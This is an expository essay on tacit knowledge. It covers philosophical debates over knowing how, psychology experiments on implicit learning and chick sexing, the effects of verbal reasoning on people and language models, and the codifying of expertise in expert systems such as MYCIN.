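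Many philosophers complained that this was obscure, or that "practically" just meant "in the way that someone who knows how to do it grasps it". Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, considers several ways to explain it. The practical grasp cannot be the feeling of one's limbs moving, because people also know how to calculate and solve puzzles, and some people have learnt to move without that feedback. It also cannot be a memory of what the action is like, since a man who has not wiggled his ears for years may have forgotten the sensation but still know how.

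Glick's more serious objection is that intellectualists may have the order of explanation backwards. He grants that a person who can use a hammer may be able to think "this is how to do it" in a way that a bystander cannot. But she may be able to think this *because* she has learnt to use the hammer. Intellectualists need having the thought to be part of what her knowing how consists in, and Glick finds no argument for that.

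*Practical Senses* (Pavese 2015) offers the most detailed answer, modelled on computer programs. Suppose one machine has multiplication built in and another can only add and count. The first can follow the instruction "multiply 6 by 4", while the second needs something like "start at zero, keep adding 6, and stop when you have added it four times". Both instructions lead to 24, but the longer one breaks the task into operations that the adding machine can already carry out, combined in ways it can also carry out. For Pavese, a practical sense represents a task in this way. The swimmer's representation of the crawl breaks it down into things she can do, whereas the beginner, who thinks of the stroke only as "that way", has no such breakdown.

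Pavese's account makes practical modes of presentation much less mysterious. In *Featured Philosop-her* (Pavese, 2016) she treats them as a kind of concept, and a concept as a way of determining what a thought is about. Her account also explains why people who grasp a task practically can do it, since they can do every part. But dividing a task into parts has to end in operations that the person can carry out without further instructions. A follower of Ryle will say that these operations are the skill, or at least the part of it that nobody has reduced to facts. Other critics, such as Ellen Fridland and Neil Levy, argue that the brain's representations of movement are not concepts. Pavese has since extended her account to include practical representations that are not conceptual.

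### The ski instructor and the man who could not remember

Stanley and Williamson thought that a person can know how to do something without being able to do it. Their example was a ski instructor who knows how to perform a certain stunt and can teach it but cannot perform it himself. If they are right, Ryle's followers are wrong to identify knowing how with ability.

It matters why the instructor can't do the jump. If he once could but bad knees now prevent him, a follower of Ryle can say that he still has a general ability but can't use it in his circumstances, like a pianist who has broken her wrists. If he never could, it is more natural to say that he knows how *one* does the jump but not how to do it himself. Ryle allowed for such people in 1945, when he remarked that a man might know enough general truths about driving to teach it well and still drive stupidly.

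The example is also awkward for Stanley and Williamson. Their definition requires some way of jumping that is a way *for the instructor* to jump, and there may be no such way if his knees can't withstand any landing. They could reply that he only needs to be able to jump that way with sound knees, but then he has a kind of ability after all. Several later intellectualists, including Pavese, accept that someone who knows how to do something is able to do it in this looser sense.

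All sides agree that being able to do something is not enough for knowing how to do it. The philosopher Katherine Hawley imagined Susie, who smokes to annoy Joe. Joe does not mind the smoke but can't stand the way she taps the packet, which she does without noticing. Susie annoys him every time she tries, yet she does not know how to annoy him.

Philosophers cite H.M. as an example of the opposite case, skill without knowledge of facts. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes to control his epilepsy, which left him unable to keep new memories of facts or events for more than a few minutes. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to draw a line between the two outlines of a star while he could see his hand, the pencil and the star only in a mirror. Over three days he became faster and made fewer mistakes, though each time he said he had never tried it before. Milner reported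 no figures for people with normal memories, but later studies found that H.M. began below them on such tasks, still improved from day to day, and kept some skills for as long as a year.

In *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, Bzdak uses the amnesic patient H.M. as a counterexample to Stanley and Williamson's view that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. One of H.M.'s tasks was to keep a stylus on a moving target. Bzdak argues that H.M. knew how to do this but, because he could retain no new facts, did not know that any particular method was a way for him to do it.

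Pavese, and Stanley with the neuroscientist John Krakauer, replied in 2013 that H.M. did need to know some facts, because he could not do the task on purpose until someone explained it to him again at the start of each session. That is true, but his drawing improved from one day to the next and the explanation did not, so what improved was something other than his knowledge of the instructions.

Bzdak's argument also has a weak point. He relies on what H.M. would deny, and the clearest example is H.M.'s denial that he had ever met the task before. But that denial concerns his past, whereas Stanley and Williamson's definition requires him to know that a certain way of moving is a way for him to trace the star. He might well have known this while holding the pencil, and expressed it by saying "like this", even if he soon forgot it.

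The case therefore doesn't refute every form of intellectualism, but it makes it hard to believe that skill consists only of facts people can recall and report. Stanley and Krakauer seem to accept this. Intellectualists have since explained the case in different ways. Yuri Cath suggests that knowing how depends on the improvement in H.M.'s movements but doesn't include it. Pavese counts the brain's instructions for movement as practical representations, which would make them part of what H.M. knew, though he could not have put them into words.

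### Shades without names

On Stanley's view, H.M. stated what he knew even if he could say only "like this". Stanley describes a punch-drunk boxer who cannot explain his technique but can act it out and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." The boxer has expressed a truth, just as someone does who holds up a spanner and says "this is the tool for the job". One objection is that a boxer's technique covers far more than he can show in a single demonstration. He can demonstrate one dodge and one punch without showing what he would have done if the other man had moved left.

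Philosophers of perception have also argued about pointing, using colours as their example. Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, asked in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) whether we have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. We seem not to. Someone comparing two strips of paint can see that they differ even if she would call both "brick red" and has no other words for either. If her concepts do not distinguish the two shades, then her experience contains something that her concepts leave out.

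John McDowell answered in *Mind and World* (1994) that she can make a concept on the spot by looking at the strip and thinking "*that* shade". Her concept is exactly as fine as her experience, because the shade itself fixes what she means. But McDowell added that to have a concept, she must be able to use it again, so her ability to recognise the shade has to outlast the experience, if only briefly.

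Diana Raffman objected in 1995 that memory for colour is too coarse for this. People can tell apart some 150 wavelengths when they see them side by side, but in experiments published by Halsey and Chapanis in 1951, observers could reliably identify only about a dozen when they saw them one at a time. When the woman looks away from the strip and back at a slightly different one, she may not be able to tell whether it is *that* shade. So by McDowell's condition, she seems to have no concept of it.

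McDowell's defenders can drop the condition and say that it is enough to keep track of the shade while looking at it. That is a reasonable meaning of "concept", but such a concept is almost useless for putting the shade into words. The woman has it only while she is looking at the shade, so she can't use it at home or in a letter. If she posts a piece of the strip to her friend, the friend can match the paint, and so can a shop that measures how much light the strip reflects at each wavelength. In both cases other people can use the information, although her vocabulary has not improved.

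### Mary

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson invented a case in 1982 that brings colour and skill together. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learnt every physical fact there is about colour and about what happens in people when they see it. One day she leaves the room and sees something red, and it seems that she learns what seeing red is like. But she already knew all the physical facts, so Jackson concluded that there are facts that are not physical. (He later changed his mind.)

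The American philosopher David Lewis replied in 1988 that Mary gains the abilities to imagine, remember and recognise red, but learns no new fact. His account explains why no lecture could have taught her what seeing red is like, just as no lecture teaches anyone to swim.

Lewis's reply depends on the dispute about knowing how. If Stanley and Williamson are right, then when Mary learns how to imagine red, she learns a fact about some way of imagining it, namely that it is a way for her to imagine red. Lewis's conclusion could still hold, because she might already have known this fact from her books and now grasp it under a practical mode of presentation. But she would then gain a new way of grasping a fact she already knew, which "ability, not fact" does not describe.

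The paint strip is a problem for Lewis too. Suppose the first color Mary sees is one exact shade, red 17. While she looks at it, she knows what it is like to see red 17. But if Raffman is right, once she looks away she can't imagine that exact shade, or tell it from red 18 when she next sees one of them. The British philosopher Michael Tye argued in 2000 that Mary therefore has the knowledge without the abilities that Lewis says constitute it. Lewis could answer that she has a short-lived ability to pick out the shade while it is in front of her. This is very close to what McDowell's defenders say about "that shade", and it has the same weakness, because she can't use the ability afterwards.

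### Putting skill into words

If the intellectualists are right, every skilled person knows some truth about how she does what she does, but it doesn't follow that she could tell anyone. In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) says that knowledge of facts looks useless for skill only because people wrongly think of it as contemplative, when it can be directly involved in action. But the less contemplative this knowledge is, the less reason there is to expect people to be able to report it.

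When catching a ball, players flick their eyes ahead to where it is going to be, although they believe that they watch it the whole way. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker thinks that to believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would get you what you want if it were true. By that standard, the players believe that looking ahead is a way to catch a ball, and they also believe something that conflicts with it. An intellectualist can accept this and save the theory, but must then say that the players know a fact they would deny if asked.

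If Ryle is right, no collection of facts amounts to a skill, but people can still write good manuals. Ryle thought that people could extract the principles of cooking, fishing and reasoning from the practice of those who do them well, and his regress argument doesn't limit how many principles they can find or how exact those can be. He denied only that memorizing the principles would make someone good at the activity. Intellectualists agree that memorizing them isn't enough, but say this is because the manual's reader still lacks a practical grasp of the facts.

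So the two sides expect much the same of the baker's card from the first section. It can be true and complete, and a new employee can still bake flat loaves until he has practised. They also agree that doing something and explaining it are different abilities, so neither theory can predict how much a particular expert will be able to say or whether what she says will be true. Finding that out for the ball players required recording where their eyes went.

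## Whether people really know what they cannot say

Philosophers who count skill as knowledge of facts have to accept that a skilled person can know facts he or she would deny. Since the 1960s psychologists have looked for such knowledge in the laboratory. In most of their experiments, people practise a task until they do better than chance, and then the experimenter asks what they have learnt. If they can't say, the experimenter concludes that they know something without being aware of it. The step from "can't say" to "not aware" has turned out to be very hard to justify.

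### Two tests for unconscious knowledge

The American psychologist Arthur Reber coined the term *implicit learning* in 1967 for learning something without being aware, at the time, of what one is learning. The standard example is a child learning the grammar of her first language. Reber also believed that people learn abstract rules this way, not just specific examples.

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, treated these as two separate claims and set two tests for the first. One of them, the information criterion, requires the experimenter to ask about the information that actually improves the person's performance. For example, a commuter might always reach the platform a minute before her train. An experimenter asks her to recite the timetable, and when she can't, he concludes that she knows it unconsciously. But she leaves the house when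 the radio news ends, and she would have said so if he had asked how she times her trip.

The sensitivity criterion requires questions that can detect everything the person is conscious of. An open question such as "What did you learn?" does this badly, because people recognise many things they fail to recall. The task also provides reminders that an interview lacks, such as the screen, the keys and the previous item. Shanks and St. John therefore recommended making the test of awareness as similar to the task as possible and changing only the instructions.

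A claim of unconscious learning could pass both tests. In a 1992 experiment by Peter Lovibond, people saw slides of flowers and mushrooms, one of which came with an electric shock. They moved a pointer throughout to show how strongly they expected a shock, while Lovibond measured their skin's reactions. The people whose pointers showed no difference between the slides showed no difference in their skin reactions either. If their skin had reacted to the slide paired with the shock, that would have been good evidence of learning without awareness.

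### Letter strings

In Reber's 1967 experiment, people memorised strings of letters that looked arbitrary but came from an artificial grammar. This kind of grammar is a small network of points joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter, and every route from the start to an exit spells a permitted string. A typical network allows MTTV and VXVRXR but not most other arrangements of the same letters. Reber then told the participants that the strings followed rules and asked them to judge which of 44 new strings fitted. They got 79% right, where guessing would give 50%, but they could not state the rules.

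Reber concluded that his participants had absorbed the rules unconsciously. His critics suspected that they had learnt something simpler, such as which letters often go together. In 1990 Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau trained people on similar strings and then showed them single pairs of letters. Of the 25 pairs that had appeared in training, people judged only three less familiar than any of the new pairs. Someone who had learnt the whole grammar should also have been able to reject both strings that contained a forbidden pair and strings in which every pair was legal but the order was wrong. The participants were good at rejecting the first kind but much worse at rejecting the second.

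Emile Servan-Schreiber and John Anderson found much the same in another 1990 study, in which they printed the training strings with gaps so that people would learn them in chunks. People wrongly accepted 26% of new strings that broke up a familiar chunk and 50% of those that put intact chunks in a forbidden order. They accepted only 70% of the genuine strings they had already seen.

Knowledge of this kind is easy to put into words. People whom other researchers asked to justify their verdicts often mentioned pairs of letters, especially the first pair in the string. So Reber's question about rules fails the information criterion.

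Knowing pairs of letters does not explain everything people learn from letter strings. People who have studied the strings can later sort sequences of musical tones built on the same grammar about five percentage points more accurately than people who have not. They must have picked up some pattern that doesn't depend on particular letters, though it could be as simple as "the first two items are never the same", which they might have been able to report.

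Reber's side also replied that a person who picks out familiar pairs may be relying on unconscious knowledge, in which case recognition does not measure awareness. Shanks and St. John answered that this leaves only free verbal report, and since everyone agrees that it is insensitive, nobody could ever establish that learning was unconscious. That is a fair complaint about method, but it does not show that recognition is conscious. Paul Reber (2013), a neuroscientist and not the Reber who studied letter strings, traces the long controversy to the practice of defining implicit learning by what it lacks. Researchers can instead define it by the parts of the brain it uses, which is more precise but does little to explain how the learning works.

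An experiment that Robert Mathews and colleagues published in 1989 is more useful for understanding tacit knowledge. They interrupted people during training and asked them to tell an imaginary partner how to recognise a correct string. Real partners then used those instructions to sort strings, and did worse than the people who had written them. Shanks and St. John attributed this to the weakness of unprompted recall, and they may be right. They accepted that people can perform better than they can report, but denied that this makes the learning unconscious.

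### The sugar factory

Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent asked people in 1984 to run a simulated sugar factory. On each turn the participant chose a workforce, from 100 to 1,200 in steps of a hundred, and the computer replied with the factory's output. The aim was to keep output at 9,000 tons. If $W_t$ is the number of workers in hundreds and $P_t$ the output in thousands of tons, the program used

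$$P_t = 2W_t - P_{t-1} + r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ was $-1$, $0$ or $1$ at random. The previous output makes this harder than it looks. A manager who starts from 6,000 tons and sensibly hires 900 workers every time will get 12,000 tons, then 6,000, then 12,000 again, apart from the random part. In a parallel version, participants had to keep a computer "person" friendly by choosing how friendly to be themselves.

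People hit the target more often in their second block of 30 turns than in their first, but they did no better on a questionnaire about how the system worked. In a further experiment, some participants received a detailed explanation of the relationship between the two blocks, and they then did better on the questionnaire but no better at controlling the system. Each kind of knowledge had improved without the other, which many psychologists took as a sign of two separate learning systems.

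Shanks and St. John proposed instead that a participant could do well by remembering individual cases, for instance that after an output of 5,000 tons, a workforce of 700 brings it to about 9,000. There are only a dozen possible outputs, so she would not need to remember many cases. She may be unable to answer a questionnaire about how workers and output are related in general, but she might easily answer if asked what she would do after 5,000 tons. Someone who has just heard the equation, on the other hand, still has to solve it on every turn. On this account, people have two kinds of knowledge, one of individual cases and one of the general rule, and may be conscious of both.

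The best evidence for two systems came from a later experiment by Neil Hayes and Broadbent. Participants generated random letters or digits while controlling the computer person, and then the experimenters changed the rule. Generating letters or digits disrupted relearning when the rule was easy to describe but seemed to help when it was hard to describe, as if a conscious system had been interfering with an unconscious one. Robin Green and Shanks repeated the experiment in 1993 and found no such difference.

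### Explaining a choice

People often give reasons for what they do even when they don't know the real ones. In a study reported in 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked passers-by which was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and they justified their choice by its quality. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, people denied that it had made any difference. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people work out the reasons for their behaviour much as an onlooker would, from general beliefs about what makes people do things.

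*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) revived an old objection to the stockings study. Shoppers tend to look along a row from left to right. Suppose each shopper compared every pair with the one before and switched unless the new pair seemed worse. With identical stockings, she would choose the rightmost pair without ever using position as a reason. She would then be right to say she chose by quality, just as someone who takes the last flat she views does not choose it because of the day she saw it.

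This is a good defence of the shopper's honesty, and perhaps of her insight into her own rule, but a weaker defence of her explanation, because she believed that one pair was better than the others and none was. A manufacturer who relied on her explanation would look in the nylon for a difference in quality that did not exist.

Nisbett and Wilson's broader claim has held up less well. Later studies found that people predict their own responses better than onlookers do, so their reports must contain information that onlookers lack.

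Experts show a similar mixture. Researchers can estimate how much weight an expert gives to each piece of information by fitting a formula to many of her decisions, then compare these estimates with the weights she says she uses. In a 1972 study of 13 professional stockbrokers, the estimated and stated weights correlated at only 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People in such studies typically overstate how much they use minor facts and understate how much they rely on a few major ones.

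Doctors did better when they only had to recognise their own habits. Clare Harries and colleagues asked them to decide on drugs for 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 facts such as age and cholesterol level. Ten months later, each doctor saw twelve bar charts, one showing how much each fact had influenced her own decisions and the others showing the same for colleagues, and picked the three that looked most like hers. The doctors' picks included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, so they had some insight into their decisions, though it was far from perfect.

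Newell and Shanks think that careless questioning accounts for much of the apparent ignorance. Judges are usually asked only once, after hundreds of decisions, how much weight they gave each fact, and they may confuse how much a fact matters to the disease with how much it affected their decisions. A study of flight instructors used structured interviews instead, and for 12 of the 19 instructors, what they said predicted their judgements better than the fitted formula did.

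Their review covers several other areas of research and finds little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agreed that there is little convincing evidence for a clever unconscious mind, but warned against inferring that no unconscious influences exist. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, accepted much of the review's advice about method but rejected its scepticism.

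A later review by Miguel Vadillo, Emmanouil Konstantinidis and Shanks supported the critics by finding a statistical fault in the evidence for unconscious learning. To show that learning is unconscious, experimenters need people to score no better than chance on a test of awareness, but a small experiment can easily produce that result even when people have some awareness. In 2016 they pooled the awareness tests from 73 studies of how people come to search familiar displays faster. Most of the individual tests had found no awareness, but the pooled results showed that people recognised the displays slightly.

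The experiments support tacit knowledge in a modest sense. People often perform better than they can explain, but much of this gap disappears when researchers ask better questions. The evidence for a separate, unconscious store of rules is much weaker.

### Sexing chicks

Chick sexing is the stock example of a skill that nobody can explain. Hatcheries want to separate male and female chicks within hours, long before the birds look different. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), expert sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. They look at the chick's rear end and simply see whether it is male or female. A professional can sort about a thousand chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy, looking at each for less than a second.

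The psychologist Irving Biederman had puzzled on and off for almost twenty years over a published set of photographs of chick genitals without finding how the males differed from the females. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes how he and Margaret Shiffrar then visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over fifty years. When they asked him to circle the important region in each photograph, he circled a pinhead-sized bump that sexers call the bead. They compared the circled areas and saw that the male's bead bulges outwards, while the female's is flat or dips inwards. They sketched the two shapes for Carlson, who agreed that this was the difference.

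They wrote a one-page instruction sheet explaining where to find the bead, and that a male's looks round "like a ball or watermelon" while a female's looks pointed or flat. Students and academics with no experience judged 18 photographs, half of each sex. Their average score rose from 60.5% before reading the sheet to 84% after about a minute with it. A comparison group who took the test twice without the sheet went from 59% to 54%, so practice alone doesn't explain the improvement.

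Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72% on the same photographs. The pictures came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, and the professionals were used to live birds, whose beads they can press and watch change shape. One photograph made a female's bead look as if it bulged, and all five got it wrong. Their score therefore doesn't show that a minute's reading is better training than a career.

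The pattern of mistakes is better evidence than the scores. Before instruction, how hard novices found a picture was only weakly related to how hard professionals found it (a correlation of 0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, as one would expect if both groups were judging by the shape of the bead.

None of the professionals remembered seeing simple diagrams like those on the sheet during training. They had learnt by sexing live chicks while an expert checked the results. They said they took about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, and then between two and six years to reach their best. They spent much of the later practice on rare types, which have to be learnt almost one by one. Biederman and Shiffrar thought an album of labelled pictures might speed this up, but did not test one.

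Contrary to the usual story, the main visual cue in chick sexing can be stated in a sentence. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", and outsiders added a clear statement of where to look and which contrast mattered. The sheet does not teach anyone to hold a chick and open its vent without hurting it, or to recognise the rarest types. Those parts of the skill may still be tacit, but they are less mysterious than seeing a bird's sex without knowing how.

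### When putting it into words makes things worse

Words helped the novices by picking out one simple contrast, but a face has no such feature. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some of them then described the robber's face, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described him were 25% worse at picking him out of a line-up. The researchers called this *verbal overshadowing*.

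Later studies suggested that the effect was much smaller, so a large group of laboratories repeated two versions of the experiment using a common plan. *Registered Replication Report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014) shows that the effect is real but depends heavily on timing. People who described the robber immediately after the video were only 4% less likely to choose him than the comparison group, while those who waited twenty minutes before describing him were 16% less likely.

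The cause is less clear. People who have described a face may later compare the line-up with their poor description instead of with what they saw. But struggling to describe a face could also make people less confident and so less willing to choose anyone. They would then pick the robber less often even if they remembered him equally well.

Researchers can also study the effect in language models, by asking the same model either to answer at once or to write out its reasoning first. The second method, *chain-of-thought prompting*, usually helps with mathematics and logic. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models on six kinds of task on which thinking in words makes people do worse.

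One experiment, based on Reber's, used 100 artificial grammars. For each grammar, the models saw 15 correct strings and then had to judge whether each of 44 new strings belonged to it. This made 4,400 questions, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model | Correct when answering at once | Correct after reasoning in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
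| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% |

Seven of the eight models did worse after reasoning, and the change for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too small to mean anything. A ninth model, OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, got 57.7% on a sample of the questions. GPT-4o got 94% on the same sample when it answered without reasoning first. This is the most striking result in the study, but it compares two different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

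The critics' point about Reber's participants applies here too. Liu and colleagues made each incorrect string by changing one letter of a correct one, which must often have produced a letter pair that the grammar forbids. GPT-4o could have scored well by detecting unfamiliar pairs, without having learnt the grammar.

In the face task, a model saw one face and had to find the same person among several others. All the faces matched in race, gender, age group, eye colour and three features of the hair, so no one could tell them apart by listing those features. All six models Liu and colleagues tested did worse when they reasoned in words. Reasoning also slowed models down in learning labels that mostly followed a rule but had exceptions, and in the worst case a model needed 331% more rounds of practice.

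On the remaining tasks, the models did not consistently share the human weakness. People become worse at noticing that two statements contradict each other when they try to explain how both could be true, but reasoning generally helped models with this, probably because their training data contains a great deal of logic. Reasoning also helped models weigh up options with many features, a task on which people may run out of memory. It made little difference when models judged how far a glass of water could tilt before it spilled, which people judge better by imagining the movement. The human results can therefore suggest where a model might go wrong, but they do not reliably predict it.

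These models are now old, and newer studies find mixed effects on other tasks. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on the letters of a string, Qwen3.6-27B did better with its reasoning switched off when it had one worked example, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended reasoning helped models work out what a speaker meant, but hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the first answer was sometimes right. For questions about what other people believe, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) links long reasoning with failure. Limiting the length of the reasoning improved the results, so the length itself probably does some harm, even if hard questions also cause both long reasoning and failure. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes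 a common pattern in which accuracy rises and then falls as the reasoning gets longer.

This evidence shows that working in words can make a system perform worse, even one trained largely on text. It doesn't show that a model has knowledge it cannot express, and a model's reports about its own processing raise separate problems.

### When to trust an intuition

If an expert can't explain a judgement, or explains it wrongly, other people need another reason to rely on it. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition.

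First, the environment must be regular enough that the cues available to the expert help predict the outcome. The link can be probabilistic, as in poker, where a good player still loses many hands. Second, the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein thought that firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, and that people who pick individual shares or make long-range political forecasts do not. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can feel just as sure of an intuition where there was nothing to learn.

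Neither condition requires the expert to say how she does it. Chick sexers meet both very well. The bead differs between the sexes in nearly every bird, an expert checks the trainee's trays, and sexers who disagree about a chick can cut it open and look. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so it had to track mistakes. Stockbrokers also get plenty of feedback, but prices move for so many reasons that they learn little from it about any one choice.

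Feedback can mislead even when it is prompt and clear. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his suspicions by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions were usually right.

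## Turning expert judgement into written rules

A hospital may want its best diagnostician's judgement at three in the morning, or after she has retired. From the 1960s onwards, artificial intelligence researchers tried to provide this with expert systems, programs that apply rules written down from what experts know. In a tutorial on building them, Stefik, Birnbaum and colleagues (1982) explained that an expert system's performance depends critically on the facts and heuristics that experts use. Heuristics are rules that usually give good results but have not been proven always to do so. Codifying knowledge for these programs was more demanding than codifying it for people, because a new employee can make sense of a slightly vague recipe card, while the programs could use only what somebody had put into them.

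### Interviews, rules and repairs

The person building the program, called a knowledge engineer, interviewed an expert and turned the answers into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". The engineer then ran the rules on past cases and showed the expert where the program had gone wrong. The expert supplied an exception or a missing condition, the engineer edited the rules, and they ran the cases again, in a cycle that could go on for years.

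In the 1970s, a group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that used several hundred rules to advise doctors on bacterial infections. One rule was that if an organism is rod-shaped, Gram-negative and grows without oxygen, there is fairly good evidence (0.6 on a scale up to 1) that it is *Bacteroides*. In a 1979 evaluation, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They found 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, while the figures for five members of the Stanford faculty ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%.

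A program for diagnosing soybean diseases shows what turning expert judgement into rules involved. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes 17 diseases using 41 features that a grower could observe without a microscope. A simple description of purple seed stain requires abnormal, purple seeds in September or October. A program that applied this strictly would reject a plant with purple seeds on 31 August, so the engineers let conditions be partly satisfied. If a pathologist said that a disease was most likely in August and less likely in July, the engineers could give August a weight of 1 and July a weight of 0.8.

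The pathologists also treated some signs as essential and others as merely confirming a diagnosis. The engineers let the essential signs provide 80% of the evidence and the confirming signs 20%. In one worked example, a plant met six of the seven essential conditions for downy mildew and one of the two confirming ones, so the program's score for that disease was

$$0.8\times\tfrac67+0.2\times\tfrac12\approx0.79 .$$

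The program offered advice from these rules only when the score was above 0.65, and it listed alternatives when several diseases scored similarly. The engineers found the 0.65 threshold by experiment and assumed the 80:20 split. So even the rules attributed to the experts contained numbers that the experts had probably never thought about.

In 1977 Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of the Stanford work, called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck in building such systems. Computers could apply rules quickly, but an engineer had to get every rule from a busy expert. The engineer might not know the field's jargon, and the expert might not understand what the engineer needed. The work also continued after the program was ready. XCON, which configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation's customers, had about 6,200 rules by 1987, and its maintainers changed roughly half of them every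 year.

### Dreyfus's objection

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that better interviewing would not help. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that skill involves know-how that rules cannot capture, and in 1986 he and his brother Stuart applied the argument to expert systems in *Mind over Machine*. They pointed out that a learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. After thousands of journeys she no longer uses the rule, because she responds to the whole situation, including the hill and the sound of the engine. If an engineer asks her for her rules, she will go back to the ones she learned as a beginner. The argument is roughly this:

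1. An expert responds to a situation because of its resemblance to many earlier ones, without applying rules.
2. The rules she states in an interview are therefore not what makes her an expert.
3. A program that has only those rules will perform worse than she does.

Dreyfus also used a version of the regress of rules argument. A program must determine which facts matter in a given case, and if engineers add rules about relevance, it must also determine when those rules apply.

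Step 3 doesn't follow from the other two, because a program can reach an expert's results by a different method. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to 200 million positions a second, without seeing the board as he did. MYCIN also did well against specialists, but its success partly supports Dreyfus, because doctors and laboratory staff had reduced the patient's case to a list of relevant findings before anyone consulted it. Hand-written rules had little success in tasks where nobody could do that beforehand, such as recognising objects or following ordinary conversation. Dreyfus was right about the method's limits in those areas, but he had not shown that it must fail everywhere.

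### What experts leave out

His account of interviews implies that experts will leave out much of what they do. Researchers have measured this with cognitive task analysis, a structured way of interviewing experts. The interviewer takes an expert through a task step by step and asks at each step what she decides, what she looks for and what else she might have done. The interviewer usually repeats this with several experts and combines their answers into one list of steps.

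Maura Sullivan and colleagues published such a study in 2014. They filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation to open the airway through the neck, and compared what the surgeons said with a list of 46 items from interviews. On average, the surgeons left out 71% of the clinical knowledge items, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. Richard Clark, who has worked on several studies of this kind, estimates that experts usually leave out about 70%.

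These figures come from very few people, and the list is an imperfect standard. A surgeon may leave out a step because she does the operation differently from her colleagues, and the list leaves out any step that nobody mentioned. In the same study's interviews, the surgeons gave 44% of the steps without prompting and 66% with it. So they could put into words a good part of what they had omitted when prompted.

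Language models can now ask the questions. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) had a model question the employees of simulated companies about a table of data. They report that it recovered the complete description 94.9% of the time. However, the employees were also language models, and each fact was already in words before the interviews began. The study therefore tests whether a program can find the right person to ask, which is useful in a large firm, but not whether it can help people put unstated knowledge into words.

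### Rules told and rules learned

Experts tend to be better at giving examples than at formulating rules, so engineers can also collect examples of an expert's decisions instead of interviewing the expert. Michalski and Chilausky (1999, a reprint of their 1980 paper) compared the two approaches on soybean diseases. They wrote one set of rules from what plant pathologists told them, and had a program derive another set from a few hundred diagnosed plants. The program took a plant with a given disease and looked for a general combination of features that matched it but no plants with other diseases. It then set aside the plants that matched and repeated the process with the rest.

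In tests on plants not used to train the program, the learned rules ranked the correct disease first in 97.6% of cases, and the rules from interviews did so in 71.8%.

In this study the "correct" disease was the one that pathologists had diagnosed, so the learned rules matched pathologists' diagnoses much better than the rules based on what pathologists said. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the experts, since the engineers could have lost some of their meaning in translation. The learned rules also had an advantage because their examples came from the same collection as the test cases. But the difference is large, and it fits the evidence from the surgeons.

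The learned rules are readable, but they do not always look like reasons for a diagnosis. In the 1983 system, the learned rule for purple seed stain had two alternatives. One required normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, and did not include the colour purple. That alternative could work well as long as no other disease in the collection fitted it. A grower whose plants had an eighteenth disease, outside the collection, might get a confident wrong answer.

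### Formulas fitted to judges

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg reported that formulas fitted to clinicians' judgements could predict patients' diagnoses better than the clinicians themselves. Twenty-nine clinicians had judged from questionnaire results whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the questionnaire scores that best reproduced that clinician's judgements, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. A 1974 review by Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan gives the average correlation with the actual diagnoses as 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for the formulas.

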